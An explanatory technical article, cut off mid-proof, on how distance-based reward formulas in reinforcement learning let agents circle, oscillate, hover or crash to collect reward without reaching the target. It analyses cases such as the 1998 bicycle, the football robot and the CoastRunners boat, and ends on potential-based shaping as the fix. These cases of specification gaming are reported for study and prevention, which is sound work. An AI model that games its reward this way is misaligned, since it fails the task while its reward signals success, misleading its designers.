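# Distance rewards that pay an agent to circle its target, and multiplying by progress as a fix

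## Why designers pay agents for being close to a target

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers use this method to train simulated and real robots, and many of the tasks involve reaching a target, such as moving a gripper to a cup, a drone to a landing pad, or a rover to a marked spot. For these tasks, engineers often base the reward on distance, so that the program receives more when it is close to the target or moving towards it.

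A distance reward of this sort usually speeds up learning. With some distance rewards, however, the program can earn more by circling the target or hovering just short of it than by arriving. Whether this happens depends on the exact formula, and even formulas that look nearly the same can differ in this respect.

### A vehicle on a plane

In a simple example, a simulated vehicle on a flat plane has to drive to a marked point. The program that controls it is the *agent*. At each time step, the agent reads the *state*, which here is six numbers, two each for the vehicle's position, its velocity and the target's position. It then chooses an *action*, two numbers that set how hard to push along each axis. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, and the purpose of training is to improve it. The simulator moves the vehicle and returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number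 computed with a formula the designer wrote.

The Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, a public test task, has almost exactly this design. The agent pushes a ball around a plane ten times a second, with a force of up to one newton along each axis. The ball counts as having arrived once it is within half a metre of the target.

What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

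G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth now. OpenAI's introductory course *Part 1* gives the intuition as "cash now is better than cash later". Discounting also keeps the return finite. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever would otherwise have an infinite return, but with discounting its return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the same quantity as a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead the agent effectively looks, so an agent with γ = 0.99 looks about a hundred steps ahead.

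One attempt at the task is an *episode*. The vehicle's episode can end because it arrives, because it crashes, or because time runs out, and these endings are not equivalent. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* separates *termination*, where the task itself is over (success or failure), from *truncation*, where something outside the task, usually a time limit, cuts the episode off. Many learning methods estimate the worth of a state partly from their own estimate for the state that follows. At a termination there is no following state, so the learner counts the future as zero. At a truncation, correct code still adds the estimated future reward, because the vehicle could have gone on earning. (Programmers often got this wrong, since versions of the Gym library before 0.26 gave one "done" signal for both.)

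If the episode ends when the vehicle arrives, the vehicle also stops receiving any rewards it was collecting at each step, which is harmless when there were none.

### Paying only for arrival

In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding an agent for intermediate steps. They argue in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. In their chess example, a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game, so the designer should reward only winning.

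For the vehicle this advice gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step, which is the default in Point Maze. A reward that the agent receives only when the task is done is a *sparse reward*. (People use the term loosely. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) observes that only a handful of the studies that blame sparse rewards for their difficulties define sparsity at all.)

The sparse reward states the task well, provided there is some discounting. With γ = 0.99, arriving on the 20th step gives a return of about 0.83 and arriving on the 200th gives about 0.14, so the best policy drives to the target as quickly as possible. Without discounting, the two returns are the same. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a maze robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. It shows no improvement however long it trains, because escaping after ten thousand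 steps gives the same return as escaping after ten.

The sparse reward is hard to learn from. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and random pushes mostly cancel out. Suppose the target is 20 metres away and half a metre counts as close enough. A vehicle that picked a random bearing and drove straight would hit the target about once in 126 tries. A vehicle that picks a new direction every metre, which is nearer to what an untrained policy does, needs about 400 steps to get 20 metres from its starting point, and it will probably have gone the wrong way. Every miss earns exactly 0, whether the vehicle ended up one metre from the target or forty, so the learner has no reason to prefer the near miss. In a small board game with a few legal moves, random play eventually wins. In continuous control, the agent chooses from a continuous range of pushes and has to get a long run of them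 roughly right before it receives its first reward.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how many accidental successes are enough for an agent to learn from a sparse reward. Their reward was −1 for every step until arrival. Until the first success, this is no more informative than a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, since all failures of equal length score the same. They counted how often an untrained policy hit the target by accident in 20,000 steps, and judged that an average of ten hits was enough. Their learner updates itself on batches of 256 remembered steps, so at that rate roughly one batch in eight contains a success. With suitable time limits, random behaviour produced between 11 and 19 hits on each of four real robots, and all four learned their tasks from camera images. For one robot arm,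 raising the time limit from 6 seconds to 30 cut the average from 13.0 hits to 7.8, presumably because an arm in a useless position then stays there longer.

Sparse rewards are workable, then, when accident supplies a few successes to learn from. The vehicle 20 metres out may not get any.

### What shaping adds

*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to a sparse one so that the agent learns faster. For a vehicle, the obvious intermediate reward is based on its distance to the target. Distance is available at every step, takes one subtraction and a square root to compute, and distinguishes a near miss from a far one, which the sparse reward does not.

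Rewarding an agent for being close to its target can speed up learning. On a simulated two-jointed arm, Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each of three rewards. The agents that received the negative distance to the target, plus a bonus for being inside it, learned quickly. Those that received −1 per step learned more slowly and more erratically. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that has to reach a target orientation. The shaped reward depended on the direction and size of each move, the sparse reward was −1 per step, and both added 100 for reaching the target. The agents trained with the sparse reward learned more slowly but had caught up by the end of training. Shaping saves training time in cases like this, but if the untrained policy never reaches the target, an agent may learn nothing without it.

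*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) lists many recent robotics projects that use only sparse rewards, along with much work on obtaining denser ones. Benchmarks tend to offer both sparse and dense rewards. According to *RDA* (2026), the official dense rewards in ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, typically combine distance-based shaping with a bonus for success.

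### Four distance rewards

"Distance-based" covers several different formulas. Write d for the distance to the target before a step and d′ for the distance after it.

A *proximity reward* is a positive reward, given at every step, that increases as the agent gets closer to its target. One example is 1/(1 + d′), where d′ is the distance to the target in metres. It equals 1 at the target and shrinks towards 0 far away. The dense version of Point Maze uses e^(−d′), which falls much faster with distance. At 4 metres it is 0.018, compared with 0.2 for 1/(1 + d′).

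*Negative distance* is −d′. It is 0 at the target and negative everywhere else, so each step carries a penalty that shrinks as the agent approaches. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents it as the alternative when a reward based only on whether the agent reached the target is too sparse. The Farama Foundation's Reacher task, in which an arm must move its fingertip to a point, uses it together with a penalty for large actions.

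*Signed progress* is d − d′, the fall in distance since the last step. It is positive when the agent approaches the target and negative when it retreats. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) uses this reward in a toy environment where the agent moves a rigid body to a target point. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* navigation tasks multiply it by a constant and add a bonus each time the agent reaches the goal. Some designers instead use *closing speed*, the part of the agent's velocity that points at the target. For short steps the two are nearly equivalent, because closing speed multiplied by the step's duration is very nearly the fall in distance.

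Signed progress penalises an agent for moving away from its target, even when it has to do so to get around an obstacle. In a maze task from *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" receives a reward at each step equal to its speed towards the goal, and a one-time reward of 2,500 for getting within a metre of it. A wall three blocks wide stands across the direct route, so the ant is rewarded for walking up to the wall and then has to accept negative reward to get around it. A designer who sees an agent stuck at a wall like that may well decide to stop penalising detours.

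That gives *one-sided progress*, max(0, d − d′): the fall in distance when there is one, and zero when the agent moves away.

Here is what each formula gives when the vehicle drives from 5 metres to 4 metres in one step, and when it then drives back.

| Reward | Formula | From 5 m to 4 m | From 4 m back to 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity reward | 1/(1 + d′) | +0.200 | +0.167 |
| Negative distance | −d′ | −4 | −5 |
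| Signed progress | d − d′ | +1 | −1 |
| One-sided progress | max(0, d − d′) | +1 | 0 |

Every row gives more reward for the approach than for the retreat, so all four formulas favour the right move at any single step. This is probably why people swap one for another without much thought. But the agent maximises a sum over many steps, so it also matters a great deal whether the reward for the retreat is positive, negative or zero. The proximity reward gives the vehicle five sixths as much for backing away as for approaching. Negative distance penalises both moves. Under signed progress, the penalty for the retreat exactly cancels the reward for the approach, while one-sided progress gives zero for the retreat, so the vehicle keeps what it earned by approaching.

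### Two ways to go wrong

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that distance rewards may introduce artificial local optima or bias the policy towards suboptimal strategies. The ant at the wall is stuck in a local optimum. Going round the wall would still earn it the most, because of the 2,500 reward at the goal, but it first has to try moves that earn less. Better exploration would get it there. The second failure is worse, because when the formula rewards some other behaviour more than arriving, better exploration only helps the agent find that behaviour sooner.

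A *degenerate strategy* is a behaviour that earns high reward without doing the task. An agent that adopts one engages in *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their first example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead.

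Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification, not the learning algorithm, and note that a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. They also name shaping as a source of the problem, because shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that they reward only differences between scores given to states. Distance rewards have caused this kind of problem since at least 1998, when an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles.

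A designer choosing among the four formulas therefore needs to know both whether each one speeds up learning and whether the vehicle would reach the target if it learned the policy with the highest return under that formula.

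## How a distance reward makes circling pay

An agent following the best possible policy for its reward will reach the target only if doing so earns more reward than every way of not reaching it. For the vehicle on the plane, we can check this for each formula with a few lines of arithmetic. In the examples below, γ is 0.99 and the vehicle moves up to one metre per step. The episode ends when the vehicle comes within half a metre of the target, which earns it a one-time *arrival bonus* B.

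### Proximity reward: stay close and never arrive

If the vehicle stays where it receives a reward p at every step, its return is p/(1 − γ). With the proximity reward 1/(1 + d′) and γ = 0.99, staying one metre from the target gives 0.5 per step, so the return is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If arriving ends the episode with a bonus of 10, staying one metre away returns five times as much as the bonus.

If the vehicle delays arrival by one step, it gains p and loses (1 − γ)B to discounting. Here it gains 0.5 and loses 0.1. The same is true at every later step, so the vehicle never arrives. With these numbers, staying anywhere within 9 metres of the target earns more than arriving at once.

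In general, arriving wins only if

B > p/(1 − γ),

where p is the largest reward per step that the vehicle can keep collecting without arriving. (The arrival step may carry a proximity reward too, but that adds at most 1 to the left side.) Just outside the half-metre radius p is 0.67, so the bonus has to be about 67. Lowering γ to 0.9 brings this down to 6.7 and a bonus of 10 is then enough, though an agent with that γ looks only about ten steps ahead.

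A vehicle that can brake will park just short of the target. One that has to keep moving, like an aeroplane, can earn the same reward by circling the target at a constant distance.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) derived a version of this for agents that learn by imitation. Their agent receives a reward for each action that resembles an expert's, and the episode ends when it completes the task. Suppose it copies the expert until one step before the end, and then alternates forever between a wrong move, which earns nothing, and a right one. This earns more than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618, and practical values of γ are nearly always higher.

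They also trained agents in five small grid worlds. When the reward was the same positive number at every step, no agent completed a task. When it was positive but depended on how closely the agent resembled the expert, the success rate was 3% in the simplest world and zero in the other four, and the episodes ran to the time limit.

Some designers have anticipated this problem. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves between street-level photographs towards a goal and starts to receive a proximity reward within 200 metres of it. At 150 metres, the proximity reward is half the reward for reaching the goal, so an agent that could collect it at every step would earn as much every two steps as it would by reaching the goal. The designers therefore gave it only once per photograph, and only when the distance was falling, to stop agents from "harvesting early rewards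 around the goal". They concede that a longer route can still earn slightly more than a short one.

### One-sided progress: drive away and come back

One-sided progress, max(0, d − d′), rewards the vehicle only for getting closer to the target, so parking beside the target or circling it at a constant distance earns zero. To keep earning reward, the vehicle has to move away, which is not penalized, and then approach again.

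A vehicle driving in a circle earns reward on every lap, unless the target is at the centre. Suppose the circle has radius ρ and its centre is D metres from the target. If the target is outside the circle, the distance to it varies between D − ρ and D + ρ, and the vehicle earns the decrease, 2ρ, on each lap. If the target is inside, the distance varies between ρ − D and ρ + D, and the vehicle earns 2D per lap, which approaches zero as the centre approaches the target.

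Circling beside the target earns 2ρ per lap of 2πρ metres, which is 1/π, or about 0.32, per metre driven, whatever the size of the circle. Driving straight towards the target and back earns 0.5 per metre, so a vehicle that can reverse should drive back and forth. One that can't should circle, as the simulated bicycle did in 1998.

A vehicle one metre from the target earns 1 + B if it arrives on the next step. If it instead repeatedly backs off a metre and returns, it earns 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²), or 49.7, after discounting. The bonus B therefore has to be at least 49 to prevent this. Apart from the bonus, the direct approach can never earn more than the starting distance, while only discounting limits what the vehicle can earn by moving back and forth.

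The table gives the average reward per step on two circles of radius 2 metres, one centred on the target and the other centred 5 metres away.

| Reward | Circle centred on the target | Circle beside the target |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity reward, 1/(1 + d′) | +0.33 | +0.17 |
| Negative distance, −d′ | −2.0 | −5.2 |
| Signed progress, d − d′ | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided progress, max(0, d − d′) | 0 | +0.32 |

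The proximity reward depends on the vehicle's position, so the loop with the highest reward stays close to the target. One-sided progress depends on how the distance changes, so an agent can collect reward by looping anywhere on the plane, even far from the target. If a designer sees an agent orbit its target under a proximity reward and switches to one-sided progress, the orbit will disappear, but the agent may then find a loop that exploits the new reward.

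### Signed progress, and a gate that breaks it

Under signed progress, approaches and retreats cancel, so the rewards around a closed loop add up to zero. Discounting leaves small remainders, but because distances can't be negative, no path can earn more than its starting distance. Any reasonable arrival bonus is added to that total, and only for vehicles that arrive.

This holds only if the reward penalizes every retreat. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes a case where it did not. The task was to find the place where a photograph was taken and stop there, facing the right way. The reward, proposed a year earlier under the name ZER, used signed progress for the distance. It also used signed progress for the angle between the agent's heading and the goal, but only within one metre of the goal.

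Agents learned to enter that one-metre zone facing away from the goal, collect reward for turning towards it, leave, turn away again outside, where there was no penalty for doing so, and re-enter. If the angle is in radians, a half-turn earns about 3.1, so four visits earn more than the 10 available for stopping correctly. Training reward rose sharply while the success rate fell. Each half of the reward looks harmless, and the fault comes entirely from applying the angle term only inside the zone, which lets agents gain reward for turning towards the goal without losing it for turning away.

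*Think before Go* (2026) uses the same reward, including the gate. It reports that agents tend to oscillate over short distances and backtrack, and it adds penalties for path length and for revisiting. It attributes the behaviour to the reward not explicitly penalising redundant motion. That is true, but *OVRL-V2* goes further by explaining that, with the gate in place, some of this motion earns a reward.

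### Negative distance: any exit will do

With −d′ as the reward, an agent that stays just outside the half-metre radius receives a penalty of 0.5 per step, or 50 in total. Arriving ends the penalty, so the formula discourages circling without needing a bonus.

A crash also stops the distance penalty, because it ends the episode. Suppose a vehicle is 20 metres from its target and one step from a wall. Driving to the target incurs a penalty of 19 on the first step, then 18, and so on down to 0, for a discounted total of 179. Hitting the wall incurs only about 20. The best policy is therefore to crash at once, unless crashing carries a separate penalty of at least 159 or the arrival bonus makes up the difference.

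Jena and colleagues also tested a reward that was the same negative number at every step. In an empty room where the goal was the only exit, every agent learned to reach it, even though the reward contained no information about the task. The success rate was zero in another world, where the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ended the episode whether or not the agent had opened the red one first.

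*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same effect in a balancing task. The program had to keep a pendulum upright, and the episode ended if it tipped too far. When every step carried a cost, training could settle on tipping the pendulum over to end the episode. The paper suggests penalising termination or adding an "alive bonus", a positive reward for each step before the end, and recommends positive rewards over costs by default.

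This is good advice for balancing, where the task is to keep going. But if a vehicle has to reach a target, an alive bonus rewards it for each step before it arrives, so it can again gain by delaying its arrival. Per-step rewards should be positive for tasks that should last and negative for tasks that should finish. With either sign, if episodes can end in both success and failure, the designer has to check the size of the terminal rewards.

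### Circling that the reward does not cause

An agent seen circling its target may be exploiting a loophole in the reward, but it may also be unable to turn tightly enough or have learned badly.

The tightest circle a vehicle can follow at a fixed speed has a radius equal to its speed divided by its maximum turn rate. At 2 metres per second and 1 radian (57 degrees) per second, that radius is 2 metres. *Coordinate-free Circumnavigation of a Moving Target via a PD-like Controller* (2020) proves a more general condition for holding a circle round a moving target, which reduces to this ratio when the target is stationary.

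A vehicle with minimum turning radius R can reach a target at an angle θ from its direction of travel by turning only if the target is more than 2R sin θ away. *Integrated guidance and control framework for the waypoint navigation* (2019) uses this condition to rule out waypoints for a miniature aircraft. If R is 2 metres, a target 3 metres directly to the side is too close. A vehicle that turns towards it as hard as it can will circle it indefinitely, so it has to slow down or drive away first. The underwater robot in *Vision-Based Goal-Conditioned Policies for Underwater Navigation in the Presence of Obstacles* (2020) had this problem with a waypoint 90 degrees to its left. It swam at constant speed and turned the correct way, but drag kept it from turning fast enough to hit the waypoint.

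Learning can also fail when the reward's best policy is sensible. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) shows a policy getting stuck at a local optimum that a distance reward creates. A simpler example comes from a PyTorch forum thread, *Very simple environment with continuous action space fails to learn effectively*. The agent moved around a square one unit wide and received −d′ per step, +10 for arriving and −10 for running out of time after 500 steps. Staying half a unit from the target for a whole episode totals −260, so arriving is far better. Yet after a million training steps, the agent reached the target less than half the time and otherwise headed into corners. Switching to signed progress did not help. A second user kept that change, cut the arrival reward to 0.2 and raised the learning rate tenfold, and the agent then seemed to improve.

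Circling can also have causes other than the reward. In *How to stop a Learning Agent when he reaches his goal?*, a thread on the Unreal Engine forum, a student describes an agent that drives to its goal and then keeps swinging around it. Someone replied that a reward based on proximity was the cause. But the episode ended early only if the agent strayed too far, not when it arrived, and the reward was highest at the goal itself, so sitting still there would have earned more than swinging. The reward explains why the agent stayed in the area, but the swinging more likely came from control problems or unfinished learning. The student found the steering choppy, and the video was recorded during training, when agents normally vary their actions at random.

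We can tell whether the reward, the learning or the vehicle causes the circling by writing a path to the target by hand and computing its return under the same reward. If the observed circling has a higher return than the handwritten path, the problem is the reward. If it has a lower return, the agent has not learned the best policy. If nobody can write a path the vehicle can follow, the problem is its speed or steering.

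### A robot arm with one-sided progress in its reward

One-sided progress is still in use. In November 2026, Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point behind two pillars that it could not see. Leaving out the terms that concern the pillars, and a small penalty for changes of speed, the reward at each step was

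−d′ + max(0, d − d′) − 0.05,

plus 5 for coming within 3 centimetres of the goal, which ended the episode. The arm moved at most 5 centimetres per step, γ was 0.99, and an episode lasted up to 100 steps. Hao chose the one-sided form so that the arm could make detours without an extra penalty. The speed penalty doesn't deter swinging, because it compares only the sizes of successive actions, and reversing at full speed leaves the size unchanged.

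Suppose the arm swings between a distance a and a distance a + s. On the way in it earns s for progress. Over the two steps it also pays a and a + s for distance, and 0.1 in step costs. The total is

s − a − (a + s) − 0.1 = −2a − 0.1.

The swing length s cancels because, with both terms at weight 1, the penalty for the extra distance on the way out equals the reward for the progress on the way back. Since a is at least 0.03, each swing loses at least 0.16 in reward. Swinging forever is worth about −8 and arriving on the next step is worth about +5, so under the published weights swinging is not advantageous anywhere in the workspace.

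The weight on progress would have to rise from 1 to about 4.2 before the arm could swing at the edge of the goal without losing reward, and to about 6.3 before swinging earned more than collecting the bonus. Even without the distance term and the step penalty, swinging would earn only 2.5, half the bonus. The vehicle on the plane needed a bonus of 49 because it covered a metre per step, whereas the arm covers 5 centimetres.

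Hao reports no swinging. With the smallest pillars, 5.7% of episodes ended without the arm reaching its goal or hitting anything, and the paper does not establish why. The progress term probably did not cause these failures, because removing it barely changed the share of episodes that reached the goal without a collision, from 94.3% to 93.7%. The penalty for approaching the pillars is a more likely cause, because the failures were concentrated among the farthest goals and policies trained without this penalty did not have that weakness.

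The early-exit problem did appear in preliminary runs, in a form that calculating the best policy alone would not have revealed. A collision ended the episode, and arms trained without the penalty for approaching the pillars ended up colliding every time. This is far from optimal under the published weights, since a successful reach had an average return of 3.27. But until an arm has found the bonus, colliding is the best thing it has tried. Wandering about 40 centimetres from the goal for 100 steps loses around 45 in reward before discounting, while hitting a pillar within a few steps loses about 2. Once the arm collides every time, it never gets far enough to find the bonus. Hao solved this by letting the arm pass through the pillars for a penalty of 0.2 per step, so that a collision no longer ended the episode.

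## Recorded cases: a bicycle, a football robot and a racing boat

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The agent used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the return each action leads to and corrects its estimates for recent actions after every step.

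In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm used a one-sided progress reward, which rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They wrote that it did this because the reward function rewarded the circles and because circles of a certain size are "physically very stable" on a bicycle.

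We can check the first reason by assuming that the reward was one point per metre gained. On a circle of radius 30 metres, the bicycle earns 60 points per lap, so after about 17 laps it has earned as much as it would from the whole 1,000-metre journey. This takes 25 laps at a radius of 20 metres and 10 laps at 50 metres, but the bicycle rides about 3.1 kilometres in each case.

The same arithmetic suggests that the reward only partly explains the circling. Riding straight at the goal earns a full point per metre, while circling earns about a third of a point. If arriving ends the episode without a bonus, circling forever is better than arriving only for an agent that looks more than about 2.6 kilometres ahead. At one metre per step, that requires a discount factor γ above roughly 0.9996. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks 100 metres ahead and should ride straight. Even an agent with a γ above that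 threshold would do best to ride most of the way to the goal before it starts circling.

So circling around the start was probably not the best policy under this reward, and the second reason must partly explain the behavior. A bicycle that has learned to balance but not yet to steer can easily settle into a stable circle, while heading for a distant point takes skill it doesn't have yet. The reward doesn't push it out of the circle, since it earns points for half of every lap and gets no penalty for the other half.

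Signed progress, which penalizes the agent for moving away from the goal, would remove the net reward for circling. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the goal, with one network for balancing and another for steering. They warned that reward functions of this kind have "to be designed with great care".

Two bicycle controllers from 2026 do not use a reward for distance to a goal. One of them, *CycleRL*, gives the agent a constant reward for every step it stays upright, plus rewards for matching a commanded speed and heading. An episode ends after 64 seconds, or earlier if the bicycle leans more than 45 degrees. Positive rewards at every step are harmless here because there is no goal the agent could avoid reaching in order to collect more of them. A bicycle that circles also loses heading reward for most of each lap.

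The bicycle in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) has a destination but can't observe where it is. It receives rewards for forward speed, for staying on the trail and for coming to rest in the final zone. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its original value, so the designers rely on the speed reward to teach the agent over long distances. That reward doesn't depend on whether the bicycle is heading toward the final zone, so on an open field it would reward riding in circles just as much. The trail's boundaries leave much less room for circling.

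### How the circles moved to the goal

In the 1998 experiment, the bicycle rode in circles up to 100 metres across, about a kilometre from the goal, but many later accounts put the circles in the wrong place. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely used list of such failures, describes the reward correctly, including the missing penalty, but states that the bicycle circled the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes it circling the goal at varying distances. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), it rode in small circles and collected reward "for moving near the goal but never reaching it".

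The two paths exploit different rewards. A bicycle riding in a circle centred on the goal earns nothing under one-sided progress, but it does earn a proximity reward. With 1/(1 + d′), a bicycle 30 metres from the goal would get about 0.03 per step, compared with 0.001 for one circling a kilometre away.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal, and this reward failed. A designer who learned from a retelling that the bicycle orbited its goal would blame a reward for being close, and could choose the 1998 reward as the fix.

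Marklund and colleagues' version is at least compatible with the real reward. If the distance to the goal varies during a lap, the agent earns points for the part of the lap where it gets closer. Circling is also close to what a very patient agent should do under one-sided progress, as worked out above. In this sense the mistaken story is more logical than the true one, which may have helped it spread.

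### The football robot

The football robot is less well documented. Later authors trace it to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), a theoretical paper that aims to explain some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping. The robot's designers added a reward for touching the ball. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible.

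The accounts that cite Ng and colleagues for this story describe the robot's behaviour but give no learning algorithm, reward sizes or other results. The story illustrates how a reward can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens or how large the reward for touching the ball has to be to cause it.

The vibration suggests that the robot was rewarded for each new contact with the ball. If it had been rewarded for every moment of contact, it could have leaned on the ball and stayed there. Vibrating is better only if the robot has to break contact before it can be rewarded again. The vehicle does the same thing when it backs off a metre in order to return.

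Even a small reward for touching the ball could add up to more than the reward for scoring. If a goal is worth 1 and a touch 0.01, a robot that touches the ball five times a second earns the equivalent of a goal every 20 seconds, without having to get past any opponents.

Reducing the reward for touching the ball would make vibrating less attractive, but the robot could compensate by vibrating faster or for longer. A theorem by Ng and colleagues supports a more reliable fix, in which designers give each state a score and reward the robot for changes in that score. The robot would gain reward when it got the ball and lose the same amount when it lost the ball. Vibrating would then bring no net reward, apart from small remainders due to discounting, but the robot would still get an early signal that reaching the ball is useful.

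### The racing boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games and used the game's own score as the reward instead of writing one.

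The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

Forbes and colleagues summarise this as an agent that learned to "short circuit" a racetrack by repeatedly crashing into obstacles. Their summary leaves out the important fact that the boat earned points from targets it could hit more than once. The fires and collisions were side effects that reduced its score too little to matter.

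The boat's reward doesn't depend on distance, but it has the same flaw as one-sided progress, because the agent can collect the reward for an intermediate step repeatedly without losing anything. The bicycle could move away from its goal without penalty and then be rewarded again for approaching it. The boat doesn't even have to undo its progress, since the game puts the targets back.

Human players had the same opportunity but mostly raced anyway, presumably because they cared more about winning than about points. The agent was rewarded only for points. A score that works well enough for people can therefore fail as a reward for an agent in the same game.

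Clark and Amodei propose several remedies but report no tests of them on this game. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. People could also evaluate the agent's behaviour, and they suggest that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them, but Clark and Amodei warn that an agent that has seen many games with a small penalty for leaving the road may infer that leaving the road is never very serious.

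A simpler fix would be to count each target only once, much as the street-navigation agent received its proximity reward only once per photograph. The boat could then get rewards for only three targets in the lagoon and would have to move on to earn more. It would still get no direct reward for crossing the finishing line.

A bonus for finishing would give the agent a reason to complete the race. Based on the reported scores, and ignoring discounting, a bonus of a little over a fifth of the average human score would have made an ordinary human race score higher than the agent's loop. With discounting, the bonus would have to be larger, because it comes at the end of the race, while the agent earns rewards in the lagoon throughout. The agent would also have to finish at least once in training to discover the bonus, which is the usual difficulty with sparse rewards.

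### An aircraft that was supposed to circle

Circling can also be the correct behaviour. In *Addressing Undesirable Emergent Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning UAS Ground Target Tracking*, Lehman, Hackett and Valasek trained an agent to fly a small fixed-wing aircraft with a camera fixed to look out of its side. The agent had to keep a stationary ground target in view. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so it has to orbit the target.

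The reward was highest when the target was at the centre of the image and fell as the target moved away from the centre. This is in effect a proximity reward, measured in the image rather than on the ground. The episode ended if the target left the image or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. An orbit would therefore seem ideal for the agent, since it can keep collecting reward for as long as it keeps the target in view.

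The agent dived at the target instead of orbiting it. The problem didn't show in the usual training curves, where reward and episode length both looked stable. Lehman and colleagues first replaced the aircraft model, but the agent still spiralled down. They then added a penalty for dropping below a set altitude, which greatly reduced the diving, but episodes were still short. Agents trained with four learning algorithms all lasted about 400 time steps, or four seconds of flight, though they flew very differently. One cut the engine immediately, while another went straight to full thrust. Further changes to the reward roughly doubled the episode length, but the agent still didn't orbit.

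The larger improvements came from changing what the agent controlled. Lehman and colleagues added a conventional flight controller, so the agent chose quantities such as speed and bank angle instead of moving the control surfaces directly. Episodes grew to about 1,350 steps. When they let the agent choose only the bank angle, it stopped diving and began to turn, though it did not complete a full circle. Finally, they had it choose twice a second instead of a hundred times. Together, these changes made the average episode about 49 times longer, kept the aircraft from hitting the ground, and also let the agent follow a target that moved at random.

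Lehman and colleagues explain the last step by the delay between starting a turn and benefiting from it. If the benefit takes five seconds to arrive, the agent must make 500 consecutive decisions at a hundred per second, but only 10 at two per second. Discounting may also have contributed. If γ was 0.99, a typical value, the agent would have looked about one second ahead at the higher rate and about 50 seconds ahead at the lower. Looking one second ahead, it could learn that diving keeps the target near the centre of the picture, but not that diving ends in a crash.

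Each agent kept the changes made to the previous one, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. But the altitude penalty and the other changes to the reward were not enough by themselves to produce an orbit. The original reward may already have favoured orbiting over diving for an agent that looks far enough ahead. A designer can test this by comparing the returns of a handwritten orbit and a dive, first with the γ and decision rate used in training and then with a longer horizon. If the orbit has the higher return only with the longer horizon, adding more penalties to the reward is probably the wrong first step.

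## Potential-based shaping: paying only for differences between states

A year after the bicycle experiments, Ng and colleagues worked out which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Adding a reward of this form is *potential-based shaping*.

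For the vehicle on the plane, the obvious potential is Φ = −d, which is highest at the target. A step from distance d to distance d′ then earns d − γd′, which is signed progress with the new distance multiplied by γ. When γ is 0.99, this factor adds only 1% of the new distance to the reward for a single step, but the differences add up over an episode.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has two directions. If the added reward has the form above, the same policies are best with or without it in any environment. If it has some other form, there is at least one environment in which it makes a worse policy come out best.

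The potential form is safe because nearly everything in the sum cancels. With discounting, the shaping rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … add up to

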